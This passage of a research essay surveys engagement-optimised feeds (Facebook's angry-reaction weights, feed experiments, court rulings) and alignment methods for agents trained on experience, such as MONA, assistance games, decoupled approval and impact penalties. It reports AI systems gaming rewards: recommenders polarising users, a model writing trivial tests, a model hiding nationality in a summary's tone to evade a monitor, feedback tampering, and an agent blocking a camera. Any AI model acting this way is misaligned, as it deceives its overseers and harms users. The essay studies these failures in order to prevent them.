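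The measure gave points for different kinds of interaction and took account of the relationship between the people involved. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* lists some of the values from January 2018: 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare, and between 15 and 30 for a written comment. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" had each counted as five likes since 2017. Reacting takes an extra step, so Facebook treated it as a sign that the post had made a greater emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). That inference is reasonable, but the impression a post makes can also be one of anger.

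Comments had the same weakness, because the formula counted them whether people were catching up or arguing. BuzzFeed published a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained in an email to Facebook that news videos and articles about animals or self-care were doing poorly by comparison. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which reviewed the email, notes that BuzzFeed had a financial interest in what went viral.

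Merrill and Oremus quote a Facebook employee who warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague who replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. According to another internal report that year, the 2018 change had boosted articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns.

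People who wrote for the feed also adapted to it. Political parties in the EU, India and Taiwan told Facebook's researchers that the change had "forced them to skew negative", according to *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, Newser's summary of the Journal's reporting. The ranking rewarded certain posts, and people who wanted an audience wrote more of them, which did not require a model to plan it.

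Newser also reports that Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he worried that they would reduce engagement. Facebook lowered the weights slowly. By September 2020, a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, and the angry reaction was eventually worth nothing. Removing its weight had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of the Post's story. Cunningham and colleagues say that in 2021 Facebook also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

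About three years passed between Facebook's decision to count an angry reaction as five likes and its decision to cut the value of reactions. The delay can't have been technical, since changing one number in a formula is among the easiest corrections to make. The leaked documents show that Facebook's researchers found the fault well before the company had finished fixing it. However, the documents give only a partial view of the company's reasoning, and nobody knows what the feed would have looked like without the 2018 change.

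### Why a learner could gain by changing its users

A recommender can get more clicks by learning what people like or by changing it. Suppose a user watches 50 percent of the hobby videos a system offers and 40 percent of the angry political ones. Each week of political videos raises the share of political videos the user watches by 10 percentage points, up to 80 percent.

If the system makes 100 recommendations a week and counts only the current week's views, it will always offer hobby videos and get 500 views in ten weeks. If it also counts later views, it can offer politics from the start and get 40 views in the first week, then 50, 60 and 70, and 80 a week after that, for a ten-week total of 700. With no end date, offering politics from the start yields more discounted views than always offering hobby videos for any weekly discount factor γ above about 0.52.

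*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, distinguishes between present and revealed incentives. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. Here an incentive to make the user fond of angry politics is present, but it stays hidden because a short-sighted ranker never learns to act on it.

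Krueger and colleagues tested learners in deliberately tiny environments, where a learner that discovers such an incentive is sure to act on it. They found that changing the training method can reveal a previously hidden incentive, for example when an outer process selects among several short-sighted learners by their results. A company's experiments could act as this outer process. If the company runs two short-sighted rankers for a year and keeps the one with more daily users, it may keep the one that happened to make people fonder of angry politics, even though neither ranker was optimizing for that. Silver and Sutton's bi-level scheme also has an outer process, so the same thing could happen there.

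In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh consider recommenders that plan ahead. They define user tampering as influencing people's preferences or opinions to get more engagement from them later. They trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates the long-run value of each action, on simulated users of political media. It learned to polarise them early on, because polarised users responded more predictably to later recommendations. They also argue that the known remedies for similar kinds of tampering don't work for user tampering. This case is harder because a recommender can't do its job without influencing its users, whereas an engineer can try to keep an agent away from its own reward code.

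Carroll and colleagues tried a penalty instead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they compared an RL recommender that maximised engagement with one that they also penalised for shifting users' preferences in ways they considered unsafe. They then scored the same recommendations by three sets of preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
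|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences under this recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences the user would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised recommender looks better when judged by the preferences users have after it has changed them, but what it showed them had almost no value by their original preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 percent, a loss a company would have to be willing to accept. Someone must also decide which preference changes count as unsafe. Using original preferences as the standard would penalise a recommender for introducing someone to jazz.

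All these results come from simulations whose designers decided how the users' tastes would respond. They show that a long-sighted learner will exploit changeable tastes if it finds them, but not how changeable real people's tastes are or whether any platform's recommender has done this.

### What happens when researchers change real feeds

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked the users about both sets. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06) but liked the ranked political tweets less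 (by 0.18).

It is harder to find out whether a feed changes people's opinions. Four large experiments have tried:

- During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months.
- Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for a week. The 1,256 participants mostly didn't notice. *Science* published the study in 2025.
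- Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023.
- Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. The rankings favoured such things as constructive posts, or news from credible sources.

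The table gives their main results. Degrees are points on a scale from 0 to 100 on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a political party's supporters.

| Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: ranking off | None detected | Time down 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram |
| X: fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | None detected |
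| X: more hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party | None detected |
| X: ranking on | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| X: ranking off | None detected | None clearly detected |
| Three platforms: alternative rankings | Gap in warmth between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.20, X up 0.32 |

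Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for part of the disagreement. X users who switched the ranking on started to follow conservative activists it had shown them. Those follows remain when the ranking is switched off, so the users would have kept seeing the accounts in a chronological feed. If the same thing happens on Facebook, the 2020 experiment could have found no effect because its participants had already followed such accounts before it began. However, only 24 percent of the participants in the X study had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may be easier to influence in this way.

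The experiments also differed in what they changed. A chronological feed removes much more than the ranking by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the 2020 experiment, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 70 percent. Piccardi and colleagues left everything in place except the hostile posts. This may be why they found an effect on feelings between parties, while Gauthier and colleagues, who compared whole feeds, did not.

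Even the effects that researchers did find are small. Stray and colleagues' overall index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. An experiment that compared the averages of two groups would need about 21,500 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Stray and colleagues could use fewer because they also had each person's earlier answers. A company that runs a two-week test and looks at clicks would not detect it. We can't tell from these experiments whether such a small effect is trivial or would matter a great deal when it reaches billions of people for years. The experiments also don't measure how politicians and publishers would change what they write if a whole platform changed its ranking.

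The results for platform use are more encouraging. On X, people spent slightly more time with the alternative rankings, so a platform's existing formula isn't always best even for the platform. In a simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed would have increased engagement in about a third of the months studied. A company may therefore be protecting a formula that harms its users without benefiting the company, as Facebook apparently did with the angry reaction.

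### What surveys and quality scores added

Platforms have long known that clicks are a poor target, and several have changed what they optimise for. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back.

YouTube later lowered the scores of videos that a classifier labelled "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5 percent less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group that still had the old ranking. Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment when it removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. This group was more active after a month but less active after two years.

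A company that relied on a two-week launch test would have dropped YouTube's change and kept the version of Facebook with more clickbait. This arguably supports Silver and Sutton, since an agent that learned from long-term results might have discovered that low-quality content drives people away. But it might equally have discovered the strategy in the political-video example, which also gives poor results at first and better ones later.

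Some platforms also ask users directly, for example about whether a post was worth their time. Few people respond, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered and uses the predictions in its ranking. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were using surveys about individual posts. One of them reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. A chat model's reward model also predicts people's judgments, and both carry the risk that hard optimisation will exploit their errors.

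Better surveys would not settle what to optimise. When Milli and colleagues reranked each user's tweets by what the user had said they wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell, almost entirely because the new ranking removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and a version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided the problem.

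Stray and colleagues found the opposite conflict, in which rankings that made people less polarised also slightly worsened their reported experience of the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two of the five rankings, one that added news and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. Tuning the feed to user satisfaction, as in the bi-level scheme, would have moved it away from both rankings, even though the news ranking reduced polarisation the most.

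### What the courts changed

Courts have begun to hold platforms responsible for designs that keep people watching. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed young people. Meta is contesting the verdict, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports the judge's findings that Meta intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep users on its platforms longer, and that these features contributed to depression, self-harm and suicide risk among young people. Meta said it would appeal.

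These findings concern a whole product, so they are limited evidence about ranking by itself. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of digital media, says in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) that it is unclear which features do the most harm. She adds that the evidence for each feature alone will be weaker because the features work in combination.

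The judge ordered time limits and warnings but did not restrict recommendations, autoplay or infinite scroll. Meta's competitors use these features too, and he reasoned that restricting only Meta would harm the company. The same problem shaped the settlement Meta reached with 52 attorneys general later that month, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion and gives teenagers the option of a chronological feed, but Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $5 billion of it depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. A company expects to lose users if it weakens the engagement reward its recommender learns from and its rivals do not, whatever its engineers think of that reward.

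### How far the precedent reaches

Silver and Sutton expect people to notice when a reward is going wrong and change it. Facebook employees did notice, but the feed's users didn't control the weights, and the people who did were also trying to increase engagement. So correcting a reward also requires someone with the power and a reason to change it. Under Silver and Sutton's scheme, a company would still build the outer process and decide how much the user's opinion counts.

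Feeds are much weaker evidence for what Byrnes and Cohen fear. When Facebook set the weight on anger to zero, the ranking stopped counting anger. It had no plans that the change could disrupt and no means of protecting the weight. Most rankers don't pursue long-term reward at all, so their record can't show whether a capable agent that did would resist correction. Nor is it evidence that such an agent wouldn't manipulate its users, since a ranker that pursues only short-term reward has little chance of learning how.

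A personal agent could face milder commercial pressure than a feed. Someone who pays for a health agent, for example, can cancel it, and its maker doesn't have to sell their attention to advertisers. But a feed can only choose among posts that other people wrote, while a health agent could write its own messages for one person, see how that person responds and try again the next day. Its effects could also be harder to measure. Researchers struggled to measure what feeds do to people even when thousands of users saw comparable changes, and if an agent treats every user differently, they would have no obvious group to compare anyone with.

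## Research that would prepare for agents trained on experience

Researchers have partial remedies for most of the failures described so far, but have tested them mainly in toy worlds or on small language models. Many of the remedies would also make an agent less likely to find the unexpected strategies that Silver and Sutton want from it.

### Designing the reward function

Engineers today mostly improvise their reward functions. The true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, which gives an agent little to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts replace it with a denser reward that they adjust by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applies eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and finds flaws in nearly all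 of them. Such checks don't make an agent less capable or require a language model, but they only catch mistakes that somebody already knows how to recognise.

Byrnes thinks the harder mistakes persist because hardly anyone studies them. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a short talk published in December 2025, he says a 300-page RL textbook probably spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet the reward function is a small piece of code with a large effect, since reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward would make the same training produce a system that is superhuman at losing.

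Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, and he expects every such reward to produce a schemer eventually. His main example is a penalty for lying, which in practice penalises only getting caught. In *Reward Function Design*, a "starter pack" for other researchers, he suggests rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. People have rewards like this. For example, someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, although nothing around them has changed. Curiosity is another example, but Byrnes thinks it makes misalignment worse, so rewarding thoughts isn't safe in itself.

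*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) proposes giving AI agents two human drives. Sympathy reward is the pleasure of believing that a friend is happy, and approval reward is the pleasure of believing that someone you like thinks well of you. The paper warns that an agent with sympathy reward alone might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval reward is supposed to prevent this. People constantly imagine how they look to others, and this develops into pride in being honest or helpful. Pride is partly about what a person is doing right now, so it gives them less reason to seize power to bring about some future outcome.

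Engineers might build this by letting an agent watch a lot of video of people, finding the parts of its network that represent human emotions, and connecting those parts to the reward. The agent would also talk with people who judged its work. Nobody has done any of this, and Byrnes calls even his account of the human drives a sketch.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. If reward keeps shaping what a continually learning agent wants, the agent's desires fit the reward ever more closely, including the reward's loopholes. If the shaping stops, the agent's desires stay fixed while its understanding keeps changing. An agent that wants "human flourishing" might then apply that phrase very strangely after inventing technologies that nobody had in mind when it learned the phrase.

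Stopping all such updates on a fixed date wouldn't solve this, because the agent may learn the wrong desire first. "Don't get caught misleading people" is probably easier to learn than "don't mislead people", since getting caught immediately changes how people react. Byrnes therefore looked for ways to pause only some updates. He suggested that human compassion works like this, because people learn it in one another's presence and don't unlearn it when alone.

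In 2026 he partly withdrew that suggestion. He now thinks that pausing updates leads to things like phobias, and that compassion depends more on the reward responding to the right belief, such as the belief that someone is suffering. When engineers have to choose, he leans towards letting the updates continue, as human societies do, though he finds both options "intuitively unacceptable".

Byrnes believes that an agent of this design could still be very capable, because it would keep learning facts and making plans. It wouldn't need a language model. The programme's weaknesses are that it hasn't been tested in experiments and that it assumes human instincts are a good model to follow. One commenter pointed out that for most of history, people with ordinary instincts lived alongside slaves and rarely objected. If much of modern decency comes from culture, an agent would need some of that culture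 too, and the obvious source is the human text that Silver's company plans to leave out.

### Leaving the agent unsure of its goal

Another commenter proposed that an agent should treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, not as the valuable thing itself. An agent that was uncertain whether its reward reflected what is valuable would have a reason to avoid actions it couldn't reverse.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes inverse reward design, in which an agent treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. For example, a health agent rewarded for lowering resting heart rate might infer that its designer was thinking about exercise and hadn't considered beta blockers. It would then distrust the high reward that beta blockers appear to offer.

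An assistance game includes the user as well. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a goal, θ, that only the person knows. This changes what the assistant maximises:

Silver and Sutton's inner level: the average return with θ fixed at its current setting

Assistance game: the average return over every θ that is still possible, weighted by its probability given what the person has done

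Suppose an assistant helping to build a house thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the person wants walls four blocks high and a 30 percent chance that they want three. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so each block in the fourth row is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and the assistant builds the row. The person then breaks one of those blocks. If people break a wrong block 20 percent of the time and a right one 1 percent of the time, the probability that the person wants three-block walls rises to (0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01), or about 90 percent. The assistant now expects to gain by removing the rest of the row itself.

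The assistant treats the broken block as information about the goal it was pursuing all along, whereas an agent with a fixed θ would treat it as damage to repair. This is why supporters of assistance games hope that agents like the assistant would accept correction.

Until recently this had worked only in tiny environments, mostly with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. A standard RL method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero with a network that also predicts the goal and the person's next action, and it uses those predictions to search through possible moves.

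With a simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant placed 27 percent of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 200 to 158. In a separate test, real people built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They were especially impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

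A small change to the reward could have spoiled this. The researchers tried rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it placed, to give it a clearer signal. They note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The method works without a language model but needs a good model of the user. Simulated builders that only maximised reward finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. The best user models combined search with imitation of five people the researchers had recorded. Laidlaw and colleagues have only sketched a version for chatbots, in which one language model would play a user with a hidden task and another would judge whether the task was done.

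The Minecraft assistant was also trained on houses with blueprints that determined the reward exactly. A health agent would lack this advantage, because nobody can specify a good life that precisely. If the user's real goal isn't among those the agent considers possible, the agent can become confident in a wrong one. Once confident, it learns little from further corrections, so it has less reason to defer to them.

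### Approving each step in advance

An agent can also do harm through a plan whose separate steps all look innocent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for such plans even when nobody can detect them. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training makes the agent short-sighted, and an overseer supplies the foresight:

Ordinary RL: choose the action with the highest average of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

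MONA: choose the action with the highest R₁ + A

A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the action's results. The agent can still contribute to a long project, but it learns to take a preparatory step only if the overseer can see why that step is useful.

In their main experiment, a small Gemini model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated each test as valid and correct, without considering whether the tests covered the whole problem. This rating counted for a tenth as much as the share of tests that the code passed. Suppose the model can write thorough tests, of which its code passes 60 percent, or trivial ones, of which it passes them all. If both sets get a rating of 0.95, the choice looks like this:

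| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | What ordinary RL counts | What MONA counts when the model writes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | 0.60 | 0.695 | 0.095 |
| Trivial | 0.095 | 1.00 | 1.095 | 0.095 |

With ordinary RL, the model learned to write trivial tests. Over ten training runs with each method, models trained with ordinary RL earned more reward than those trained with MONA but wrote worse code, as measured by separate tests that the models never saw. Both methods used the same ratings.

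The table also shows that the protection is modest. MONA gives the model no reason to abandon thorough tests, but it doesn't give it a reason to write them either. If trivial tests got even slightly better ratings, training with MONA would favour them too. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the method can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers.

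In a loan experiment comparing MONA with ordinary RL, a model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

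Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval instead. The hidden signals came back. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible before seeing whether it works. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and want to move away from it.

So MONA gives up part of the expected benefit of learning from experience. Farquhar and colleagues say an agent trained with it would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to discover a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The agent could still surpass people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action reflects how well an expert could expect to do from that point, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But they don't recommend the method for today's systems,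 where developers can usually find and fix cheating.

Byrnes has an objection that applies to MONA, though he doesn't direct it at MONA by name. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that an AI without desires about the future would be too ineffective to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also expects that an AGI would need to carry out unfamiliar strategies by itself to compete with unrestricted rogue AIs.

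This objection is strong if the task is to stop a rogue superintelligence, but much weaker for ordinary work. A doctor could probably approve most of what makes a health agent useful, one recommendation at a time. If an agent takes thousands of actions a day, developers would need a trained model to approve them, and the agent could learn to exploit that model's errors one step at a time. Developers can also let the agent look a few steps ahead. In a simple grid world without a language model, this helped when the approval was unreliable, but looking too far ahead led the agent to block a camera and collect its reward twice.

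### Feedback that the agent gains nothing by corrupting

Under MONA, the agent still has a reason to manipulate whoever approves its current step. Decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2020, addresses this by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out the first, asks the overseer for feedback on the second, and learns only about the second.

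Suppose an agent either helps, which deserves a score of 1, or tampers with the feedback, which deserves 0 but turns whatever score comes back into 10. It currently does each half the time:

| Action | Average score if the overseer rates the action taken | Average score with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 |
| Tamper | 10 | (0 + 10)/2 = 5 |

Tampering still turns half of the scores into 10, but it does so equally often for both actions, so helping still scores higher on average and the agent learns to help. Uesato and colleagues proved that this method works for a natural class of corruptions, and the method, which doesn't require a language model, also worked in simulated three-dimensional worlds.

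Decoupled approval fails if the corruption of the feedback depends on which action the overseer is asked about. For example, an agent that persuades its user that manipulation is good for them raises the scores of manipulative actions in particular. The overseer also has to judge actions that nobody has carried out, which limits the agent's performance in much the same way as in MONA.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

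An agent that stays close to a trusted policy has less opportunity to exploit its reward, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's penalty for departing from such a policy worked fairly well in simulation. Farquhar and colleagues object that distance from a policy doesn't measure danger, since a large change may be harmless and a small one disastrous. They add that developers can't easily judge how strong to make the penalty if they can't see the cheating it is meant to prevent.

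Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits the danger more directly. The agent ranks the plans that the trusted policy might produce and picks at random from, say, the best 1 percent, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy causes a catastrophe once in a million plans, the agent causes one at most once in 10,000. But its plans are only as good as the trusted policy's best 1 percent, and somebody has to decide which percentage is safe.

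Both methods need a trusted policy to start from, usually a model trained to imitate people. In 2024, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell showed why relying on such a model can fail. Even if a person would never do some terrible thing, examples of their behaviour can't establish this with certainty, particularly for new situations, so a model trained only on those examples gives the act a small probability.

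Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the idea that, in some new situation, the person would follow a simple harmful strategy from then on. An agent that follows this strategy pays a total penalty of at most:

log(1/0.001) = log 1,000 ≈ 6.9

The total penalty is nearly the same after ten steps or ten million, because once the agent has behaved this way for a while, the imitator assigns a high probability to it continuing. An agent that plans well can therefore look for an unfamiliar situation, incur a small penalty once, and do as it likes afterwards. If the imitator were a perfect copy of the person, it would give the strategy zero probability, and the penalty would be infinite.

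Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, although they found some evidence for it when they trained a language model with RL. They propose forbidding anything the person might not do, instead of only what the imitator thinks the person wouldn't do. This is safer, but it rules out most behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

### Penalising side effects

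Impact penalties don't require a trusted policy. They discourage an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. In the version that Alex Turner and colleagues developed, the agent keeps track of how well it could pursue some other goals, which may be random, and pays for changing that:

penalty = average size of (ability to achieve another goal after the action − ability after doing nothing)

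The formula penalizes both gains and losses in an agent's ability to achieve other goals, so it discourages the agent from gaining power and from breaking things. A health agent that took control of a user's bank account would become better at achieving many goals, so it would receive a large penalty even if the account helped it improve the user's sleep. In simulations based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules, a penalty based on one random extra goal was enough for an agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects. The agent performed only slightly worse and didn't use a language model.

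The drawback is much greater if the task is to change the world. Silver and Sutton's climate agent couldn't lower carbon dioxide levels without having a huge impact. "Doing nothing" is also a poor standard for an agent that has run for years. If a user depends on its reminders to take heart tablets, silence could do more harm than any other option.

### A predictor that does not act

Bengio would prefer to avoid agents where possible. His proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, and both are supposed to report their uncertainty. It would have no goals in the world, including any about what people do with its answers.

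Such a system could also check an agent's proposals. If the health agent proposed fasting, the predictor would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the company would block the proposal if the chance was above some limit. The predictor would need some command of language for people to question it in words, but the agent wouldn't need any.

In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors proposed a predictor that never acts, as a research plan without a working system. Such a predictor couldn't do the work an agent does unaided, though scientists could still use its answers. Using it to check an agent's proposals would preserve more of the agent's abilities, but the developers would have to keep its verdicts out of the agent's reward. Otherwise the agent would learn to write proposals whose dangers the predictor underestimates, just as it would if a human doctor judged them.

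### Constraining every update

All of these methods have to survive further learning. One way to protect a behaviour is to remove from each update the part that would damage it. In the earlier example of an agent with too little caution about chest pain, the task gradient was (−4, 0) and the safety gradient was (1, 1). Engineers can subtract the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety:

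(−4, 0) − (−4/2) × (1, 1) = (−2, 2)

Here −4 is the inner product of the two gradients and 2 is the squared length of the safety gradient. The table shows the result of a step of 0.1:

| | Task loss | Safety loss | Score for users with chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| After an ordinary update | 6.48 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| After a constrained update | 7.22 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The constrained update achieves about half of the improvement and does no damage. It doesn't need a language model, but it needs stored examples of users with chest pain, and it won't protect behaviours without stored examples. It can also miss the start of a problem, because if the agent were perfectly safe at first, the safety gradient would be zero and the first update would be unconstrained. In this example, the score for users with chest pain would then rise from 0 to 0.4 and stay there, whereas ordinary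 training would keep raising it.

Testing every update, as Cursor does, complements this because a test can cover an agent's conduct as a whole. Testing takes computing time and delays improvements, especially if each user has a separate agent.

### How to divide the effort

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes estimates that more than 90 percent of alignment researchers work on language models. The figure is only a rough guide, because he mentions it in passing, doesn't say how he reached it, and is in the minority himself. But clearly very few people work on reward design for agents trained without human data.

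The best reason to add more is that this research takes a long time. Byrnes spent years studying how human social drives work before he had even a sketch, and he still has no reward function. In the scenario he plans for, other groups build similar agents within a year or two of the first, and possibly within months, which would leave no time to start the research from scratch. Ineffable Intelligence is already trying to build an agent of this kind. The research can be cheap. Laidlaw and colleagues designed their Minecraft environment so that university laboratories could afford to use it, and the code for MONA's grid world is public.

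However, these agents may never arrive, or may look quite different from what researchers expect. Byrnes himself says the algorithm he has in mind doesn't exist yet. Language models are in use now, and research on them already covers a lot of RL, including most experiments on reward hacking, manipulation and drift. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that the same questions arise for language models, whose rewards often come from a written specification that another model interprets. Work on new kinds of reward could also help people build the dangerous agents sooner, as a commenter on the starter pack warned.

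Much of this disagreement disappears at the level of methods, because MONA, decoupled approval and constrained updates could all be useful both for language models trained with RL and for agents trained without any text. Researchers can therefore justify working on them whichever kind of agent comes next. The remaining gap is narrower and consists of rewards that could make an agent care about people without any human text, and ways to tell whether it does. Researchers who work only on language models are unlikely to fill this gap by accident. A few dozen more specialists would make a large difference to this work, and other research would lose little by their move.

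Some developments would justify a much larger shift. The clearest would be an agent that had learned without human data and did well at open-ended work outside games and mathematics. Researchers can check Silver's prediction of very strong evidence by October 2027. If companies began updating a separate model's weights for each user, work on constraining and testing updates would become urgent even if no new kind of agent appeared. Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 2* that concern about language models should grow if much more of their ability starts to come from RL. Developers would have a particularly strong reason to act on that concern if the models' written reasoning stopped being readable, because much of today's monitoring depends on reading it.

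Researchers could train small agents entirely on experience, apply the safety methods that work for language models, and see which ones fail. If nearly all the methods still worked, Byrnes's case for a separate field would be much weaker, which would favour leaving research effort where it is now.
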